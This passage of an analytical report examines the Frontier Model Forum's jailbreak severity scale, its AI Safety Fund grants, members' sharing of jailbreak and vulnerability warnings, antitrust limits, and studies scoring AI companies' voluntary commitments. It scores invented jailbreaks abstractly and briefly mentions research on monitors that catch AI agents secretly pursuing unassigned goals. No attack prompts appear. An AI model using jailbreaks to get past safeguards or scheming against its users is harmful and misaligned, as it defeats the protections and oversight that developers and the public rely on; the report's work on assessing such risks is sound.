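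Two invented jailbreaks show how the scores add up. Jailbreak A is easy to find online, needs no skill and works for many kinds of attack, but gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. It scores 0 for gain and 3 in each of the other categories, for a total of 9. Jailbreak B is hard to find, hard to use and works for only one task, but for that task it gives attackers everything the model can do. It scores 3 for gain and 0 in the other categories, for a total of 3.

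B rates as more serious than A, even though A's scores add up to three times as much. A's zero for gain gives it the lowest rating whatever its other scores, while B's 3 gives it a higher rating than its total suggests. A developer with time to fix only one of them should therefore fix B. The FMF stresses that a zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and that developers should still deal with it through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

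Tom's Hardware calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" to the FMF's scale, and the order of the categories is the same. The main changes between July and November were:

- **Names:** breadth became capability scope, ease of weaponization became ease of deployment, and discoverability became ease of discovery.
- **Points:** Anthropic's scores for capability gain ran from 0 to 4, and the FMF's run from 0 to 3.
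- **Grouping:** Anthropic added four separate scores. The FMF sorts them into severity and likelihood first.
- **Limits on the total:** Anthropic treated the total as a minimum that assessors could raise. In the FMF's version, capability gain limits the rating in both directions.
- **The top score for capability gain:** Anthropic reserved it for output at the level of a human expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The FMF compares the jailbroken model with one that has no safeguards.

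The new top score could cause confusion when the model is weak. A complete jailbreak would make the model as useful as it would be without safeguards, which suggests a 3, but an attacker might still do better with a free tool, which suggests a 0. The ceiling rule implies that the score should be 0. Anthropic's wording avoids the problem because it compares both ends of the scale with what attackers could otherwise do.

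The FMF's scoring for scope is also rather coarse. A jailbreak that unlocks two unrelated kinds of attack gets the same 3 points as one that unlocks every kind, although the universal one is presumably more worrying.

### How a careless rival lowers everyone's ratings

Both scales compare a jailbroken model with whatever else attackers can use, including other companies' models. Some of those models are easy to misuse. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research non-profit FAR.AI reports running the same attacks against four leading models. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest.

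If a poorly protected model already helps anybody with a certain kind of attack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a well-protected model has a capability gain of zero. One developer's poor safeguards therefore lower the ratings of jailbreaks in every other developer's models.

That makes sense for deciding what to fix, because fixing the strong model wouldn't stop an attacker who can use the weak one. But it would be a bad way to judge how carefully a company protects its model. A developer could get many zeros because its safeguards fail only in trivial ways, or because its competitors' safeguards are worse. FAR.AI's leaderboard is better for comparing developers, since it tests every model the same way.

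A rating also doesn't show whether anyone has used the jailbreak to do harm. Kumari cites Microsoft's advice to judge the severity of an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the technique alone.

### Can outsiders use it, and will the ratings agree?

The scale exists and is public, so the answer to the first delivery question is yes, and the answer to the second is mostly yes. However, outsiders need to know how a jailbreak works to rate it. Researchers can rate the jailbreaks they find, but they often won't be able to check a company's rating of one it keeps secret.

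It is too early to expect wide use, and Tom's Hardware reports that the FMF advises against relying on the scale while it collects comments. Evidence of real use would be a developer publishing a high rating for a jailbreak of its own model, or a government citing a rating when it restricts a model. Bug bounties, which reward researchers for reporting flaws, could also use the scale to decide which reports are most urgent. An obvious place to start would be the programme Anthropic has opened on HackerOne, a platform for such reports, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

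First, however, the Frontier Model Forum has to find out whether different assessors reach similar ratings. It could have several people rate the same jailbreaks separately, then compare the results. If two assessors each rated 90% of the jailbreaks "low" and 10% "high" at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A high rate of agreement therefore means little unless the sample includes plenty of jailbreaks at every level.

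The assessors should also come from different organisations. A company rating a jailbreak of its own model would want a low score, while a competitor or a worried official might want a high one. The FMF's announcement doesn't name anyone to settle such disagreements. Two parties who had scored the four categories separately could still see which one they disagreed about, which would be better than arguing over the word "jailbreak".

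The FMF also plans to test whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. This will be harder, because assessors can agree on a rating and still be wrong. Ideally the FMF would compare ratings with the damage that jailbreaks caused, but developers try to fix the most dangerous ones before they cause any.

Maintenance matters more for this scale than for most written standards because some old ratings become too high whenever a more capable model or tool becomes public and gives attackers more options. The FMF has promised to update its method as jailbreaks change and to publish a new version after the comment period ends in December, but has given no date for it. It hasn't promised to keep individual ratings current, so readers of an old rating will need to check its date.

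### Who took part

The Frontier Model Forum's announcement quotes five companies. Amazon and Google said they contributed to the scale. Anthropic's head of public affairs thanked "the security experts across member companies who put this together". Microsoft and OpenAI praised the result without describing their role.

The FMF did not quote Meta, its sixth member. The omission may mean nothing, since a company can help with a document without commenting on it. But it will be unclear whether all the members support the scale until Meta uses or endorses it.

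The announcement doesn't credit any government body, university or independent testing group with helping to draft the scale. Anthropic, by contrast, acknowledged government feedback on its July draft. Outsiders can now send comments to the FMF, which will review them "in consultation with our members". People who find jailbreaks for a living, such as the researchers who report to 0DIN, can therefore object to the scale, but the companies whose models they break will decide what to change.

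### Pledge or shock?

The timing suggests that the suspension mattered more than the founding pledge. On 4 June, before the government acted, the FMF's executive director gave a congressional subcommittee his recommendations on AI and cybersecurity (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). He covered AI tools for defenders, information sharing, security standards and better tests. He did not mention a common scale for jailbreaks, although it would have fitted easily under standards.

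There was little sign of a common scale over the summer either. In late August, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*, the page describing its joint work in this area, still listed only one publication, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from February. The Forum promised shared approaches to threats and safeguards on the page, but that wording was too broad to show whether it planned a jailbreak scale.

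By then Anthropic's draft had been public for nearly two months, and four of the FMF's six members had been working on it through Glasswing. They had a strong interest of their own in doing so. After June, any developer could imagine losing a product because an official had heard the word "jailbreak" and assumed the worst. A shared scale would help all of them explain how serious a jailbreak was, and each would benefit more if the others used it too. As with other coordination problems, the companies needed little persuading once someone had produced a draft.

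The FMF's contribution is clearer in which companies backed the scale. Resilient Cyber doesn't name OpenAI among the companies drafting Anthropic's scale, but OpenAI endorsed the FMF's version. The members already had a joint organisation with staff, a programme of cyber work and an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, which probably helped. Without the FMF, Anthropic and its partners would very likely still have finished a scale, but OpenAI would have had less reason to adopt one that its closest competitor controlled.

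## Pooled research money and information shared among members

Developing the jailbreak scale took little more than staff time. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has tried to organise cooperation that requires money or trust between competitors. It has a research fund of about $12 million to pay for outside research, and an agreement under which its six members can warn one another of dangers, including weaknesses in their own models.

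### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's four founding developers and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to pay for independent research. The Forum's page about the fund gives its value as "$10 million+", while the annual report gives $12 million. The Forum names the donors but doesn't publish what each paid, so its accounts don't show how much came from the companies.

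One contribution appears in a tax filing. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that in 2024 OpenAI's non-profit gave $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which then ran the AI Safety Fund. If the other three founders each gave the same, the four companies supplied a third of the fund's money. But the others may have given more, and OpenAI may also have contributed in other years.

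Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, published in April 2024, made fairly specific promises about the fund. Meridian would run it independently and name the first grantees on the fund's website in July, and the research results would be public. The fund would support only work on models that developers had already released.

In the first round, the fund awarded $4 million to 12 researchers or groups it had approached, an average of about $333,000 each. The second round was competitive and drew more than 100 proposals before applications closed in January 2025. In June, Meridian announced that it was shutting down, and the FMF took over the fund. In November it awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, an average of about $473,000 each.

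The applicants had waited ten months. A plan to test AI agents could easily have gone stale before the money arrived.

They had also applied to an independent administrator, but their answer came from the companies' trade association. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) says it chose the projects through a rigorous review, and the list includes some that its members might not welcome. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors to catch AI agents *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals that their users didn't give them. But the member companies fill the FMF's board, so grantees now have a harder time showing that they are independent of those companies.

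The two rounds total about $9.2 million, which leaves at most $2.8 million of the $12 million before running costs. The FMF intends to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles. The annual report doesn't mention any new contributions.

### What the grants produced

In its annual report, the Frontier Model Forum links only two grants to specific products, the virology test and the bacterial benchmark. Both products predate the second round, so they presumably came from two of the first 12 grants. The other ten recipients may well have published papers, but the report doesn't describe any.

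The questions in both are restricted, so the fund has only partly kept its promise of public results, although some scores and papers are available.

A grant is hard to trace unless the recipient or the funder reports what it paid for. FAR.AI received money in the second round to measure the gap between models' defences and the attacks on them. It has since published a leaderboard on much the same subject, but that similarity doesn't establish that the grant paid for it.

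Seven of the 11 second-round titles describe a test, benchmark or other way of measuring risk. The University of Illinois is testing the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI. Developers need such measurements for their own safety frameworks, so they are partly paying for something they would otherwise have to build themselves. This fits the motive of making testing cheaper, although supporting evaluations was the fund's stated purpose from the start.

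### How large is $12 million?

The FMF's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and 55% to 61% of its spending in those years went on programmes. The fund's money is presumably separate, because the second round alone exceeded a year's revenue.

For comparison, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would commit $1 billion to helping organisations such as water utilities and community banks defend themselves against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. Set beside that one commitment by one member:

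- The FMF's 2025 revenue: $3 million ÷ $1,000 million = 0.3%
- The whole AI Safety Fund: $12 million ÷ $1,000 million = 1.2%

The $1 billion consists of subsidised access to OpenAI's own tools, training and technical support, which probably cost the company less than $1 billion to provide. But even if the true cost were a tenth of that, it would be more than eight times the size of the fund.

The fund compares better with philanthropic spending at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of this research, gave about $12 million to technical work on alignment and oversight in 2024, roughly as much as the developers and their partners had raised. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since increased its giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*,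 describes a single $36 million grant to Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The AI Safety Fund has stayed the same size.

### When a government chooses the grantees

The table compares the fund with two others that OpenAI or its non-profit has helped pay for.

| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project | OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme |
|---|---|---|---|
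| Size | $12m | £27m, or about $36m | Over $130m in grants nearing completion by June 2026 |
| Who pays | Four developers and several philanthropic donors | Governments, developers and philanthropic donors | OpenAI's non-profit |
| Who chooses | Meridian, then the FMF | UK AI Security Institute, with outside reviewers | The foundation |
| Main subjects | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Theory and methods for keeping AI under control | Biology, cybersecurity, model safety and young people |

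The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new backers raised the total to £27 million in February 2026, with £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, coming from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also backers. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no figure for any company except OpenAI, so the project is hardly more open than the AI Safety Fund about how much each company gives.

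The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped the shortlisted researchers improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then judged the full proposals, and 60 projects won grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

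OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that OpenAI had no part in choosing the projects and that its money let the institute fund more of those that had already passed review. The average grant was about £450,000, so £5.6 million would pay for roughly 12 projects. Because the institute already had vetted proposals waiting for funding, this is unusually good evidence that a company's money led to research that would not otherwise have happened, though another donor might have stepped in. These figures don't show why OpenAI gave the money.

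The institute also chose a different kind of research. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how to design rules and institutions around AI systems. A Stanford team is working on training methods with more predictable results. LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. None of this research will save a developer the cost of a safety test next year. A method that works would only have to be discovered once, so some of the research resembles the best-shot goods that voluntary effort is worst at supplying.

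OpenAI argued that big laboratories have no particular advantage in many kinds of research, and that somebody should explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. This is some evidence that companies will pay for research they can't direct.

Letting a government choose the grants doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, and a scientist from Google DeepMind sit on the project's advisory board. The institute says its reviewers and moderation board made the assessments, so the advisers may not have been involved in decisions on particular grants.

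Governments also change their plans, which can hurt researchers as much as a company's broken promise. In February 2026 the institute said that applications for a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

A public funder can at least write additionality into its terms. UK AISI's *Grants* asks for Challenge Fund proposals, under a separate scheme, for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers have reported on their milestones. Applicants have an incentive to say that their work depends on the grant, but the condition gives reviewers grounds to reject a project that already has a sponsor.

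Companies can also choose researchers themselves. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes OpenAI's fellowship alongside programmes that place students in Google's research teams for several months. Fellows may learn things that outside grantees could not. But researchers who hope for a job or a second grant from a company have a reason to criticise it less, and those who hope for a grant from its trade association have a weaker form of the same reason.

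### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, could outspend all these funds. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience without giving a timeline, and in March 2026 it pledged to give away $1 billion within a year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

Until recently, the OpenAI Foundation gave very little. It granted $7.6 million in 2024, including the $1 million for the safety fund and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley, on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In 2025 it gave about $41 million while holding about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Observer puts that year's grants to community organisations at $40.5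 million, which leaves almost nothing for safety research.

The foundation's later plans are much larger. In *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026), OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, which covers four areas, including the safety of AI models. An even split would give model safety over $32 million, nearly three times the AI Safety Fund, but the foundation hasn't said it will divide the money evenly. OpenAI has said the model-safety work aims for independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research, which is close to what the Charter's promise of public goods suggests.

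Zaremba promised to share details of the grants "publicly soon". On 1 October the OpenAI Foundation was still directing visitors to his essay for the latest news on AI resilience. That same day, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) named all 163 recipients of a separate $50 million fund for local non-profits, which shows that the foundation is able to publish a list of recipients.

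The OpenAI Foundation seems to be keeping its overall promise. In December, the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), relaying a New York Times report, reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over the previous eight months and had already paid several hundred million dollars of it. The total isn't broken down by subject, so it is unclear how much will go to safety research.

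### What members may tell one another

In March 2025 the FMF's members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks; harmful material planted in training data |
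| Threats | Attempts to break into models or manipulate them | Who the attackers are and how they operate |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with biological weapons; acting without human control |

Only the six members take part in the information sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for the information they receive, all limited to safety and security. These uses include detecting attacks, designing tests, improving safeguards and training a model to close a known safety gap.

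Suppose Google warns Meta about a type of prompt that gets models to explain how to grow a dangerous microbe. Meta could train its model to refuse such prompts, add them to its tests and watch for users who try them, but it could not use the warning to build a better biology assistant for paying customers.

This restriction helps protect intellectual property because a company can share a technique for one purpose without allowing its use for others. The restriction may be hard to enforce, since engineers can't forget what they have read in a rival's report. The FMF says it also built legal and technical systems to protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law, but it explains what these systems are for in more detail than how they work.

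The FMF says the agreement enables members to share, but doesn't mention any duty to do so. A member could therefore read the others' warnings and send none of its own. With only six companies, the rest would probably notice, which is one of the advantages Olson saw in small groups.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had "successfully shared" all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance on prompts that could be used for good or harm. In May, the FMF said the first year had led to concrete improvements in members' safety and security.

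The FMF didn't say how many reports members had exchanged or describe a single case, so outsiders can't check these statements. They may be entirely true, but they are consistent with the six companies exchanging a report every day or only a handful all year. The FMF could publish how many reports it handled, how many members sent at least one and how many reports led to a fix without helping attackers.

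The May document also argues that taking part in such an exchange shouldn't create a legal duty to report to a regulator, because companies would then share less. This seems right for near misses, which companies might otherwise keep to themselves. It would be more worrying if five competitors learned of a serious accident before the authorities did, but the FMF treats formal reporting of serious incidents as a separate task and doesn't propose the exchange as a substitute.

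### The antitrust problem

Competitors who exchange information can get into legal trouble even when they mean well. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, says companies have many valid reasons to share information, including through trade associations, but there is a "massive grey area" around when sharing becomes unlawful. Sharing is most clearly unlawful when it supports a secret agreement to fix prices.

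American enforcers have also challenged information exchanges without having to prove such an agreement. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) explains that the case against Agri Stats, a company that supplied data to meat producers, focused on harm to competition from the exchange itself. WilmerHale says the agencies rarely pursue this theory.

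Sharing information through a body like the FMF may still be illegal. In March 2025, the same month the FMF's members signed their agreement, the Justice Department argued in a healthcare case that exchanging information through an intermediary can break the law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The think tank ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) suggests judging an information exchange by whether the information is strategic or routine, whether it is current or historical, and whether it identifies a company or combines data from many. ITIF thinks that sharing old, routine, combined data should be presumed lawful.

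A useful jailbreak warning fails two of these tests, because it has to be current and it usually concerns a particular company's model. It is still fairly safe because it reveals nothing about prices or business plans. Reports on capabilities of concern are riskier. A developer that tells the others its unreleased model can find software flaws by itself warns them of a danger but also reveals what it is about to sell. It would be riskier still for the companies to use the channel to agree on when to release their models.

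Plunkett, Justus and Aberg (2025) write in *Parsing A Lack Of Antitrust Info-Sharing Enforcement Clarity* that before 2023, companies could manage the antitrust risk of sharing information by following straightforward official guidelines. ITIF wants the agencies to restore a "safe harbor", a set of conditions under which sharing is presumed legal, and the FMF's executive director has asked Congress for clearer guidance. Clearer rules would also help outsiders judge the companies, because at present they can't easily tell whether a developer is withholding information because of the law or because it would rather not help a rival.

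### Who is left outside

Companies will admit a weakness more readily to five others that have signed the same terms than to the public, including customers and journalists. Secrecy also keeps new jailbreaks from attackers.

But secrecy also restricts a possible public good to members and leaves non-members exposed. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's, so if the six members fix theirs and a seventh developer never hears of the problem, attackers can move to the seventh.

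The FMF has reason not to share everything with every developer, since some have weak security or little interest in safeguards. Members could release more over time, just as software companies often publish details of a flaw after fixing it. Once a jailbreak no longer works on any member's model, members have little need to keep it secret for their own protection, but it could still be used against developers nobody has warned. Those developers should be told privately before the public is.

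The FMF's founders promised channels that would also reach governments and other interested parties, so the present arrangement is narrower than they pledged. The FMF seems to accept this, as it said in February 2026 that it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI developers. In May it was still working on that expansion. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to Congress on 4 June that all six members were party to the agreement, and he didn't mention any other participant.

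Meserole also asked for clarity about export controls, which could matter a good deal if the first new member is foreign. All six current members are American companies, and neither France's Mistral AI nor the Chinese developers are members. Later that month the government used export controls to halt Claude Fable 5, which has probably made companies' lawyers more cautious about sending details of a model's dangerous abilities abroad.

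## Measuring whether pledges are kept, and whether they caused the output

Outsiders can't see the warnings that Frontier Model Forum (FMF) members send one another, but they can check many of the companies' other promises against what the companies have published. In the most thorough comparison, which covers the 2023 commitments to the White House, OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. These scores measure how well each company documented its actions. It is harder to tell whether a company acted because of its commitments.

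### Eight promises, 30 indicators

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, covers 16 companies. Seven signed the commitments in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the White House text. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies and none for an indicator it only partly satisfies.

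The researchers collected evidence that companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts. They also used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. Two of the four researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and all four then discussed the disagreements.

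The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues describe as substantial. That is less impressive than it sounds, because people answering yes-or-no questions often agree by luck. About 52.5% of the final answers were "yes". Two people who answered at random, each saying "yes" at that rate, would agree about half the time:

0.525² + 0.475² ≈ 0.50

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring how far the scorers' agreement lies between chance and perfect agreement. If both scorers' initial answers had roughly the same share of "yes" as the final ones, kappa is (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.51, which is roughly halfway.

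The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. If two careful people can study the same documents and disagree about a quarter of the items, a company and its critics can easily disagree in good faith about whether it kept its commitments.

The published paper gives the average score as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its text, while the abstract of the longer online version gives 52%. The 16 companies' listed scores average 52.5%, so the differences hardly matter. The six FMF members had the six highest scores: OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each).

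### How every company passed on cooperation

Five of the indicators bear directly on cooperation and standards.

| Indicator | Companies that passed | What usually earned the point |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a forum for shared standards and information | 16 of 16 (100%) | Membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 of 16 (56.3%) | Membership of the FMF |
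| Belonging to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 (43.8%) | Membership of the FMF |
| Sharing information with government | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | An agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute access to models |
| Working with others on ways to identify AI-made content | At least 14 of 16 | Work with a standards group, or making no audio or images |

The perfect score in the first row was easy to earn. The companies had committed to join a forum through which they could "develop, advance, and adopt shared standards". All 16 belonged to the Consortium, which the US standards agency NIST had set up, and membership earned the point even if a company didn't show that it had contributed to a standard or adopted one.

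The researchers were stricter about the third row. They didn't automatically credit Consortium members with sharing information on risks, because it wasn't clear that the Consortium did this. All 16 companies therefore passed by joining a forum that may not have performed one of the main functions the White House intended.

Companies earned points almost as easily by belonging to the FMF. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft each got the point for sharing with other companies because, according to their score sheets, the FMF "facilitates information-sharing". FMF members didn't sign their information-sharing agreement until March 2025, three months after the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Members may well have exchanged warnings informally before then, but the score sheets don't cite any examples.

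The researchers scored other memberships less consistently. IBM got the same point for belonging to the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development. Adobe didn't get it for belonging to C2PA, the coalition behind Content Credentials, because the researchers found no sign that C2PA members exchanged anything beyond public information. IBM's sheet doesn't cite any non-public exchange either.

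This indicator also favours club goods over public goods. Meta argued that it had kept the promise by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues counted only information beyond what a company had made public. A developer would pass by telling five rivals about a new danger but not by telling the whole world, which would count under public reporting instead. This is a fair reading of the White House text, which seems to refer to private warnings, but it means the score measures little of what everyone can use.

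On the last indicator, about identifying AI-made content, Microsoft got its point for co-founding C2PA and helping to write its technical specification. Amazon got the same point for joining C2PA's steering committee. A yes-or-no score doesn't show the difference between writing a standard and helping to oversee the group that maintains it.

Half of the companies didn't make audio or image models, so the researchers gave them the full four points for labelling such content. This helps explain why labelling had the highest average of the eight commitments, at 92.2%. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was 83.9%, still the highest for any commitment.

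The automatic points matter more for low-scoring companies. IBM scored 16 out of 30, or 53%. Without those four indicators, it would have scored 12 out of 26, or 46%. Apple did make audio and image models, got none of the four points, and finished with four points in total. It would have scored eight if it had not made such models. Leaving out indicators that don't apply to a company would have avoided this.

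### Silence, existence and use

A company fails an indicator if it publishes nothing about it. Google lost a point because the researchers found no published information on how it protected the *weights* of its Gemini models, the numbers that make up a trained model. It is hard to believe that Google took no precautions. IBM and Nvidia sell security services but failed the same indicator because they didn't clearly say that they used such protections for their own models. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting weights, and we can't tell how many of them had protections they didn't clearly disclose.

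The researchers acknowledge this. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly. But each indicator on protecting model weights was met by at least one company, so companies that missed one could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

The opposite problem is that almost any output, however small, can earn a point. Anthropic earned the point for "advance AI safety research" with an essay describing its research directions, and Google earned it by regularly publishing and funding such research. Both companies do a great deal of safety research, so both probably deserved the point, but a company that did a hundredth as much could have earned it too.

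The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations. Its score doesn't reflect the encryption on its platforms, which the researchers note prevents some abuse from being detected.

Of the five delivery questions, the study mostly shows whether an output exists and partly shows whether outsiders can obtain it, since the evidence had to be public. It doesn't measure whether a company maintained its research or tools, or whether anyone else used them, so a benchmark that every developer runs would score no higher than one that nobody uses.

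### What newer assessments add

The scores also describe 2024, before OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and before METR worked inside Anthropic. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses more recent evidence, up to 3 June 2026. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven outside experts read the evidence and grade each company in six areas, and the institute averages their grades.

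Anthropic came first overall with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed. The best grades were for information sharing, where Anthropic got a B+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-. Meta got a D+ in that category, and the other five companies got a D or D-.

These grades are easy to misread because "information sharing" mainly means openness towards the public and governments. The ten indicators include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, reports serious incidents and has joined international commitments such as those made in Seoul. None covers warning competitors or writing technical standards. Support for outside safety research is graded separately, under "existential safety", where no company scored above a D+.

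Companies can also improve their grade by cooperating with the institute. One of the ten indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A developer could share a lot of safety research and still have sound reasons for not signing that statement. The experts choose how much weight to give each indicator and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't work out how much these two indicators affect a company's grade.

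Expert judgement has an advantage over yes-or-no scoring, because a panel can give a thorough document more credit than a thin one. This may partly explain why Meta got two thirds of the available points on the White House commitments but only a D+ from the Future of Life Institute. The institute also judges companies against an absolute standard, while Wang and colleagues checked whether they had done what they promised, so a company can do well on the second measure by keeping a modest promise and still fall far short of what experts think is safe.

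Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic assessment of what AI developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies may have become more secretive, but the average could have fallen even if none had, because the 2025 index included new criteria and new companies, among them xAI, which scored 14.

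Pledges about elections have been just as hard to check. In February 2024, a group of technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, reviewed the results a year later but had to rely on the companies' own reports. Such a review can show which companies answered and what they claimed, but not how well their measures worked.

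### Why Forum members score higher

Wang and colleagues found that FMF members averaged 74.4% on the White House commitments, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. (The individual scores they list for those ten average about 39%.) At least three things other than cooperation through the FMF could explain the gap.

The scoring accounts for part of the gap, because FMF membership by itself could earn a company two of the 30 points, one for sharing with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Taking both points from every member would lower the members' average to about 68%, and most of the gap would remain even if the other companies lost no points.

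Size and type of business probably explain much more. FMF members are among the largest developers, with staff to write long technical reports, and the study measures what companies document. The other ten include Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, whose businesses are quite different. Wang and colleagues doubt that every company should have been given the same commitments, since strict security for model weights is barely relevant to a company that mostly doesn't develop models.

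Companies may also join because they already behave in the required way, which economists call *selection*. The FMF admits only companies whose safety reviews can delay a release, so its members would probably score well on safety practices even if membership changed nothing.

There is a similar pattern by signing date. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The two extra months can't explain much of that difference, since both groups had more than 15 months before evidence collection ended. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments.

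Inflection AI signed in July 2023 with the six companies that now make up the FMF, but it never joined the FMF. It scored 36.7%, while each of the six scored at least 66.7%, so signing early didn't guarantee a high score. We can't credit the FMF with the difference, though, because Inflection was far smaller than most of the six and lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024.

FMF members don't lead on every measure. In the 2025 transparency index, IBM scored 95, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle, according to Exame. The index doesn't refute the White House study, because it covers topics such as training data and computing power as well as risk. It suggests that membership is associated with certain kinds of documentation rather than with openness in general.

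### Separating cause from selection

One way to find out what a pledge changed is to compare companies that signed it with similar ones that didn't. Ideally, the companies in both groups would be the same size, build similar models and face the same laws. This is difficult in AI because few companies build the most advanced models, and nearly all the American ones have signed several pledges.

Comparing the same company before and after is easier, since its size and business usually change less than they vary between companies. But AI developers were publishing more about safety every year anyway as their models became more capable. We therefore need to subtract the change that happened among companies that didn't sign or join:

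Effect = (members' later score − their earlier score) − (others' later score − their earlier score)

Amazon and Meta joined the FMF in May 2024, so one could score them just before then and again in December. In December they averaged 66.7%, while IBM and Nvidia, which never joined, averaged 51.7%. The study has no scores for April 2024, so suppose that Amazon and Meta averaged 50% that month and IBM and Nvidia averaged 45%.

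Amazon and Meta would have gained 16.7 percentage points and the others 6.7, which suggests an effect of 10 points. But if both of the indicators that FMF membership can satisfy were first met in May, they account for 6.7 of those 10 points. The remaining 3.3 points equal one indicator out of 30. With only four companies, one blog post that the scorers had overlooked could produce an effect of that size.

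The calculation also assumes that if Amazon and Meta hadn't joined, they would have improved at the same rate as IBM and Nvidia. That may be wrong because Meta, for instance, was releasing powerful models for anyone to download and faced questions about their safety that IBM largely escaped.

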